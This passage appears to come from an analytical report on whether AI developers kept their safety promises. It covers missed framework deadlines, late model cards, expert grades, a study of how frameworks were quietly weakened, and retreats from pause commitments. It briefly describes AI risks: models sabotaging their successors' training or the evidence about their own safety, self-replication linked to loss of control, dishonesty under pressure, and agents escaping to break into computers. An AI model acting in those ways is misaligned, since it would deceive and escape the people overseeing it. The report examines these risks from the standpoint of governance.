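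Most companies that missed the deadline to publish a framework did not publish one later. METR's list still had the same 12 companies in December 2025, and Zhang and colleagues used it in June 2026 when they wrote that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to honour the commitment. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, also found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai, nearly 16 months after the deadline. The promise to publish a framework had no exception for companies that don't build frontier models, though some of the eight may offer that defence. The Seoul text defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

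Publishing a document didn't always fulfil the promise either. METR compared the 12 frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, but not in those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Cohere's framework covers harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are serious but not obviously what the governments at Seoul had in mind. So at most nine of the 20 signatories published a framework with the kind of threshold METR looks for, and METR checked only whether each element was present, not how good it was.

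The Future of Life Institute also records how far companies have put their frameworks into practice. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having most of their policies and safeguards fully in operation, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on theirs. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to the institute's survey, and the institute says it can't independently verify what companies claim.

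### Safety reports that came late

Companies also promised to report on individual models. Under the White House commitment, these reports should include the company's safety evaluations, and the Seoul text repeats the promise to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Neither sets a deadline, so a company could publish its report weeks after the model's public release and still say it had kept its word.

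Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document about the model's testing and limits, on 16 April. In the meantime, it opened the model to people with free accounts. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

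xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card about six weeks later. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said after the release that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public had no results to look at until the card appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report and said that it wouldn't write a separate one because the model wasn't at the frontier.

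OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than other models it had already assessed. Google's is weaker, because a model that anyone can use for free presents much the same risks whether or not the company calls it experimental. Each company relied on a term it could define itself.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

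### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's broader Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

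| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

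(The institute prints both grades for OpenAI.)

Existential safety was the weakest area. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers thought that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, and that they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". Another called Anthropic's plan sensible but "entirely inadequate".

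These low grades mostly reflect how far the companies are from what the reviewers think the danger requires, and don't mean that companies broke their promises on existential safety. A company can get an F for having no credible plan even if it never promised one, and no company could get an A if nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

The institute is also a campaigning organisation. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much these indicators mattered or whether one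 severe reviewer lowered a grade.

The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but several have campaigned about AI risk, including David Krueger, who initiated a well-known statement on the subject. Campaigning doesn't make them wrong, and a panel of sceptics would also have had leanings, but the grades are expert judgements rather than measurements. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the White House study, which used a much more mechanical method. However, both exercises favour companies that publish a lot.

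### Which promises did companies keep most often?

The White House study is the best place to look for a pattern because its 30 indicators cover very different things. Companies did very well on some and very badly on others.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describe what its model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
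| Say what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 |
| Protect children | 11 |
| Advance privacy | 10 |
| Publish its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Publish the results of adversarial tests | 5 |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the text | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

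The researchers counted only public evidence, so a promise that a company kept in private scored badly. The scores therefore can't show whether companies are more likely to keep promises when people can see them do it. A fairer comparison is between promises that a company keeps by publishing something. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Visibility can't explain that gap. Describing a model's abilities takes little work and helps to sell the model, whereas safety evaluations take staff and computing power and may produce embarrassing results. Because the easier promise was also the more commercially useful one, we can't tell from this comparison whether ease or commercial value mattered more.

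Information sharing gives better evidence that cost affects which promises companies keep. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership required little of them and probably brought in very few sales. Only seven belonged to a forum that, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government access to their models.

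Helping citizens to understand AI should also be fairly cheap and generate good publicity, yet no company earned the point for it. The scoring may have been too strict. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers decided that this didn't improve the public's understanding of AI.

The eight companies whose models produce audio or images averaged 84% on watermarking, the highest average for any commitment. This is harder to explain by low cost, because watermarking takes real engineering. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the industry body that sets the main standard for labelling such content, so each could expect its rivals to do the same work. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to mark synthetic content. Customer demand, coordination between rivals and the prospect of a law could each have contributed.

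The scores are at most weak evidence against the idea that companies keep only the promises a court could enforce. Slightly more companies showed evidence of advancing safety research, which no law required, than of advancing privacy or protecting children. Privacy has strong laws behind it, and US law requires online services to report child abuse images that they find. But differences of one or two companies mean very little, and the privacy indicator is a poor measure of whether a company obeys privacy law. Amazon got the point for publishing privacy research, while Anthropic, which has to follow the GDPR in Europe, didn't get it.

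The Seoul frameworks are a slightly better test. Companies had published all 12 by March 2025, if we count xAI's draft, and California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until that September. They weren't complying with that law, then, though they may have expected one like it. They also promised to hold back any model they couldn't make safe, which is probably the most expensive promise to keep. No law required that either, and several companies have since weakened the promise.

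Another possible explanation is that companies promised what they were already doing. Three of the Seoul signatories had a framework before they signed. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, although both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score may reflect who wrote or influenced the promise more than whether the promise changed what a company did.

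To separate these explanations, researchers would have to score the same companies before they signed, along with similar companies that never signed. Even then, we would learn little about funding. Only one White House indicator, on trust and safety teams, comes close to measuring whether safety staff have resources, and only Google and Inflection met it. Google got the point for building the team's assessments into its launch process, which gives the team some influence over a release but doesn't tell us how many people are on it.

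## How have the companies' safety frameworks changed from version to version?

Developers keep rewriting their safety frameworks, but a count of kept promises treats their wording as fixed. Anthropic alone published nine numbered versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. About three-quarters of the existing commitments that these developers changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. They also added many new commitments, so it would be wrong to conclude that they simply promise less than they used to.

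### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that have one, 43 files in all, plus nine related documents. Zhu also collected anything the companies had published to explain their revisions, such as changelogs, announcements and redlines (marked-up copies). Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had published only one numbered or dated version each. The other seven companies had 19 pairs of consecutive versions between them, and Zhu traced 12 of these in the main analysis. Five of the remaining pairs were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, which by definition shows every change.

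The study compares individual commitments, meaning statements in which a company commits itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". A plain description such as "we test every model" counts as a strong commitment, because in a policy it reads as a standing promise. Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and gave it one of six outcomes:

- retained, with no material change
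- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- relocated, so that it survives only in a related document or among non-binding recommendations
- added, with no counterpart in the older version

This produced 710 commitments, with the same promise counted again each time its company revised the document. If one part of a commitment got stronger and another part got weaker, Zhu counted it as weakened.

A change was material if it altered at least one of six dimensions:

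- scope, or what the commitment covers
- threshold or trigger, or what has to happen before it applies
- actor, or who has to do it, including whether an outsider takes part
- strength, which falls from "will" to "aim to", then to "may", then to a mere recommendation
- disclosure, or what the company will reveal and to whom
- consequence, or what the company has to do about a result

Zhu also set a rule for lists. If a company promises to test for dangers "including" four named ones and later drops one, the change counts as material because the company had guaranteed to cover all four. If the company had introduced the list with "for example", dropping an item would normally not be material.

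### The silent revision rate

Zhu classified each material change using only the company's own account of the revision. A change is "announced" if the company said there that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the company named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed, and "silent" if the company didn't identify even the group. Zhu uses "silent" to describe the public record and makes no claim about motive.

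The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It comes in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it revised its framework from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu judged that Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and unannounced changes, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, is 31% (27 of 86).

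In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The biggest change in version 3.0 was to loosen that promise, and Anthropic (2026) explained why at length in its post on the new version. The changes that the post doesn't mention are smaller. For example, Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but that it didn't yet understand well enough to set a threshold for. Version 3.0 has no such promise.

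Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company writes that it has made its security requirements "more flexible", and that statement covers ten edits, they count as ten partly announced changes. When Zhu repeated the calculation using whole sections as the unit, the strict rate across all the companies fell from 64% to 49%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

### What the comparison found

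The first column of figures below is the number of commitments Zhu traced in each older version minus the number that changed. The other columns come directly from the study.

| Revision | No material change | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 16 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 9 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
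| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 9 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 9 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 23 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 25 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI 10 to 20 February 2025 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account |
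| xAI August to December 2025 | 39 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account |

Overall, about 43% of the commitments in the older versions survived revision without material change. Of the 306 that did change, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. The share falls to 70% without the mixed cases that Zhu counted as weakened. Weakenings were the majority of changes in nine of the twelve pairs of versions. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (6 of 16 changes), Meta's 2026 framework, and a small xAI revision in late 2025.

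The 75% figure leaves out additions. Meta's 2026 framework contains 57 new commitments, more than the 49 that Zhu traced from its predecessor. Across the twelve pairs, the companies added 173 commitments and strengthened 77, making 250 changes that promised more, compared with 230 that promised less. These totals don't cancel out, because a new promise to write a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to withhold a model. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute similarly found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", which sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

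Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. On the strict reading, 252 of the 392 material changes in these revisions (64%) were silent, and on the lenient reading, 118 (30%) were. These totals exclude xAI because it published no account of any of its revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

Longer accounts of the changes weren't much better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count and still left most changes unidentified. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to miss less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Only a redline reliably shows every change. In Anthropic's small revision from 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it failed to identify two of them properly. Anthropic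 has published redlines for five of its revisions but not for the largest one.

Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the gap had the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to mention the area of a change whether they had weakened or strengthened it, but they were less likely to say so when they had weakened it. Zhu's significance test for the strict-reading gap (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent. Many changes come from the same revision and the same authors, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value would normally indicate.

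On 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 began requiring companies to publish a justification for material modifications to their frameworks, and Zhu compared revisions completed before and after that date. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. The lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%, while the share of changes that weakened a framework fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, these differences may mean nothing, but there is no sign that the new duty made companies' accounts more complete. The duty wasn't really designed to do that, since a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list every material change.

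### Which kinds of commitment changed

Zhu sorted the commitments into nine types. The silent rates below leave out xAI.

| What the commitment concerns | Material changes | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 86 | 78% | 36% |
| Thresholds and triggers | 69 | 60% | 18% |
| Safeguards in general | 69 | 71% | 29% |
| How to run tests | 65 | 72% | 41% |
| Consequences of a test result | 60 | 53% | 28% |
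| What to disclose | 47 | 69% | 29% |
| Security | 34 | 55% | 24% |
| What to test for | 30 | 46% | 25% |
| Outside testing and audits | 20 | 59% | 41% |

We can't tell from these figures which type of commitment lasted best, because the paper's tables don't show how many of each type there were to begin with or how many of the changes were weakenings. Governance may have the most changes because companies made the most promises about it. The wording of individual changes gives a better idea of what happened, although Zhu chose many of these examples to illustrate a problem.

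Several thresholds no longer include numbers. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to require progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, which Google DeepMind said "sharpened" its thresholds, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording gives outsiders no number or baseline to check. Version 3.0 also changed "Can or has been used" to "Has been used", so a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet been used that way no longer seems to meet the threshold. This change may matter more than the loss of "2x".

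Anthropic's equivalent threshold became more precise, but also harder to reach. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept the higher one, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic then clarified the higher threshold twice. In version 3.1, it explained that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady overall, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Both clarifications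 make the threshold easier to audit, but each time Anthropic chose the reading that a model is less likely to satisfy.

xAI and Naver also dropped numerical thresholds, for deception and loss of control respectively. Until June 2026, xAI's framework required its models to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model lies under pressure. That limit was very loose, but anyone with access to the model could check it. xAI replaced it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies. To reduce the risk of loss of control, Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. It replaced this with assessments before and after launch, and announced that it had dropped the performance trigger.

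Outside testing often became optional. OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second says only that OpenAI may use outside evaluators at its discretion, and its twelve-item changelog doesn't mention the change. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to external red-team testing of its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and says that xAI "may also provide" unredacted documents to outside red teams or government agencies. Zhu compared the old promise with a different sentence in the August version but agreed that xAI had weakened it. Anthropic moved partly in the other direction by requiring outside review of some of its new risk reports in version 3.0.

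On security, Anthropic's version 2.2 set out plans for audits, which it expected to include testing by "industry-renowned" experts and a check on a sample of its controls. Version 3.0 has no such passage. The closest match is in a separate compliance document, where Anthropic says its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote that document to meet its legal obligations. The move may therefore have made the commitment easier to enforce but narrower. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document, so outsiders can't check its changelog against the texts.

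Changes to governance were often small edits that made it harder to tell who was responsible. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion about improving its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the reviews became less frequent.

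Companies usually made the consequences of a bad test result more flexible. For models that reach its "high" risk threshold, Meta changed the instruction from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated this plainly in its changelog. The practical difference may be smaller than the difference in wording, because the old version also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one forbids release until Meta has shown that its safeguards do so.

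Anthropic was less clear about a similar change in 2024. In its first framework, it promised to "pause the scaling" of its models if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In the second, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", but in the changelog it described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts the change as a silent weakening, though Anthropic could reply that any interim measures had to provide the same assurance as the full ones. Someone reading the changelog would probably not have noticed the change.

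Some edits came without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its version 1.1 with another file of the same name. The original file covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but the new file covered only those that exceed them.

The commitments that lasted best seem to be those a company was already carrying out. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy didn't lower any safeguard then in place. Anthropic is still firmly committed to its filters and security controls against chemical and biological weapons, and to several internal procedures, such as having a named officer in charge of the policy and a channel for staff to report violations. Protection against theft by powerful states, which Anthropic hadn't yet achieved, became a recommendation to the whole industry. The new version dropped a promise to delete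 a model's weights in some circumstances.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework covers loss of control at greater length, but most of the added text requires reporting. It adds the danger that an AI system used inside a company might sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen, and it expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

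### Did companies loosen rules that didn't work?

Developers can fairly say that some of their early rules were mistakes. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024, the company admitted that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Most people would probably accept later tests if they were better.

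Under the first policy, Anthropic's tests also had to show that a model would stay below a threshold even with six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic later conceded that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this safety margin, and that nobody could yet estimate it with confidence. An auditor couldn't have checked the margin either, even though the specific number made it look auditable.

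Another early rule automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. This ability is closely connected with loss of control. In 2024, Anthropic decided that models at that level wouldn't need the stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. By Zhu's measure, this weakened the rule, but if Anthropic was right about the danger, it would have spent effort on the wrong models under the original rule.

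Later changes to the testing schedule are less reassuring. By version 2.2, Anthropic's framework required a new round of tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Reports may now come more often than the old tests did, but a sudden jump in effective compute no longer affects the schedule. Anthropic's post gave the new schedule but didn't mention the removal of the fourfold trigger.

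A reasonable correction can also look convenient because of its timing. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by most employees. The company argued that the main biological danger came from many people using a model with its safeguards disabled, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic first had to meet the standard that same month, so it had an obvious interest in accepting the argument.

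The defence works best when a company names the rule that failed, explains why and says what replaced it. Anthropic often did this. Google DeepMind didn't explain why it removed "2x", and OpenAI didn't mention that it had weakened its promise of outside access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly contrasts Anthropic's extensive public reasoning for version 3.0 with changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without a clear justification.

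We can't tell from the 75% figure how much of the loosening was honest correction. We would expect honest correction to tighten about as many commitments as it loosened only if the errors in the early frameworks were random, and they may not have been. Companies gave up very little in 2023 by promising strict safeguards against abilities that their models didn't have, so they probably promised too much in the first versions. Honest correction would then have loosened more commitments than it tightened. That would also explain why Anthropic weakened so many commitments, since it wrote the first framework and made unusually specific promises.

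### How far to trust the figures

AI models did most of the coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one change. Other Claude models recoded some or all of the material to test whether the results held up, and Zhu rechecked 249 rows where the codings differed. No other person coded the commitments independently, and Zhu both wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic's models also coded Anthropic's own policy alongside those of its rivals, which is slightly awkward, and a check by another company's model would have helped.

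The findings about whether changes weakened commitments seem more reliable than those about whether companies announced them. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and whether they were weakenings, but much less about whether the company had announced them. Agreement on announcements scored about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, and the strict silent rate from 67% to 64%. The lenient silent rate fell from 53% to 30%, so it depends a good deal on judgement.

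The sample is also small and uneven. Two Anthropic revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, and excluding Anthropic lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%. The sample includes only one OpenAI revision, completed in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

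Zhu counts every commitment equally, so dropping a promise to delete dangerous weights counts the same as making reviews less frequent. A company that promised little has few commitments to weaken, and the five developers that never issued a new version don't appear in the results. Zhu also counts only official explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published a detailed explanation, but Zhu's rules exclude it as one employee's commentary. Someone who had read it would probably have missed fewer changes than the silent rate implies.

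The study measures only text, and practice can move the other way, which is its biggest limitation for anyone interested in safety. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced a public list of safety goals that the company expressly declined to call hard commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounty results. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set a date and a standard of comparison and kept the original wording online, so this non-binding goal is easier to check than many of the firmer commitments that Zhu traced.

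## What happened to the promises to pause?

Companies' practice differs most from their written commitments on the promise that is most expensive to keep, which is to stop training or withhold a model they can't make safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made a version of this promise between 2023 and 2025, and each has since loosened it. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed expensive work for safety reasons, Anthropic after it had withdrawn its promise. The halts were short and partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

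### What the companies first promised

Anthropic made the clearest promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic said it would consult governments before relying on the exception.

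OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it would score the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and had to stop developing any model that remained critical despite its safeguards.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind made a more flexible commitment that did not strictly require it to pause. If a model reached an early-warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or adopt extra protocols such as more precise tests.

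In February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model might not meet that definition, even though it would be just as dangerous.

### How they loosened the promises

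Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had already put a similar clause with fewer conditions in a footnote to version 2 of its policy.

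The reasoning behind such a clause is sound for some dangers. A terrorist who can get help from an unguarded model doesn't need to defeat OpenAI's filters, so those filters prevent less harm than they used to. The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the public announcement is the only one an outsider could easily check.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind changed its framework to say that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" a hold. It also added that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. In 2026, Meta loosened its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

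Anthropic went furthest, dropping its promise to pause alone in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. This was one of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted in that version. Billy Perrigo reported in Time that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its own leaders judged both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

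According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated their pause commitments, which they called "moving the goalposts". That fairly describes the direction of the changes, but the resulting policies differed. OpenAI's version 2 still contained an instruction to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards, a difference that mattered in August 2026.

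### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic gave its main reason in the new policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe." The less careful developers would then build the most powerful systems, and the one that paused would lose its influence over rivals and governments and its access to the models that safety researchers most need to study.

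A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this argument with hypothetical numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet, because it lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

This is right if a pause is certain to hand the lead to someone else. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *r*, and that if Anthropic keeps its lead, the extra safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by *g*. Pausing is then the better choice when

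(1 − *r*) × *g* > *r* × (0.80 − 0.60)

If a short pause carries a 10% risk of losing the lead, it has to raise the chance of a good outcome by only about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a long pause carries a 50% risk, it has to raise that chance by more than 20 points, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause but weak against a short one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted something close to this. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead authoritarian rivals.

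The argument also depends on Anthropic being safer than the developers that would overtake it. If the two percentages were equal, the right-hand side would be zero and any improvement in safety would justify a pause. Every developer can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all do, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did. The obvious answer is a conditional promise to pause if named rivals do the same. Anthropic's reasoning supports replacing its unconditional promise with a conditional one, but doesn't support leaving the decision to pause to its own discretion.

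Anthropic's other reason for the change was that no single company can put some safeguards in place alone. For example, protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers probably requires government help, so a strict rule could have made Anthropic wait indefinitely. One company's protection also achieves less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from someone else.

This argument is less persuasive for loss of control than for misuse or theft. If a company's agents escape and break into other people's computers, the damage comes from that company's model, and the company can prevent it even if careless rivals pose a danger of their own.

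Anthropic's case against pausing alone is also in some tension with its account of how it influences the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates say they chose the company because of it, and other developers become more interested in copying it. If this works for pauses, other developers might soon join a company that paused alone. Amodei would probably answer that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in front, so giving up its lead would weaken its ability to set an example. That is plausible, but it makes the strategy hard to test, because Anthropic can always say that it needs to stay ahead for now to do more good later.

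The strongest practical objection to a unilateral promise to pause may be that it rewards a company for not finding danger. A company that has to stop work when a model reaches a threshold has a large financial reason to conclude that the model falls just short. Dropping the promise removes this temptation, but it also makes the test less important, because the company no longer has to stop if the model reaches the threshold.

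### What the critics said

Critics mostly dispute that Anthropic is the careful AI company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitments. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

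The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, who presumably don't all want Anthropic to pause. Many could agree that the company's actions contradicted its words but disagree about what it should do instead. The charge of inconsistency also doesn't address incentives. Someone who sincerely thinks self-improving AI is dangerous could still believe it would be worse for another company to build it first.

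Mowshowitz (2026) replies more directly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages other companies to adopt better safety practices but also to build superintelligence sooner. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example to some extent without being in the lead. The dispute therefore depends on how safe Anthropic's practices are in absolute terms, which a comparison with its rivals can't show.

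David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected from the opposite side, arguing in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He then challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their calls for a slower pace would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

### What OpenAI stopped

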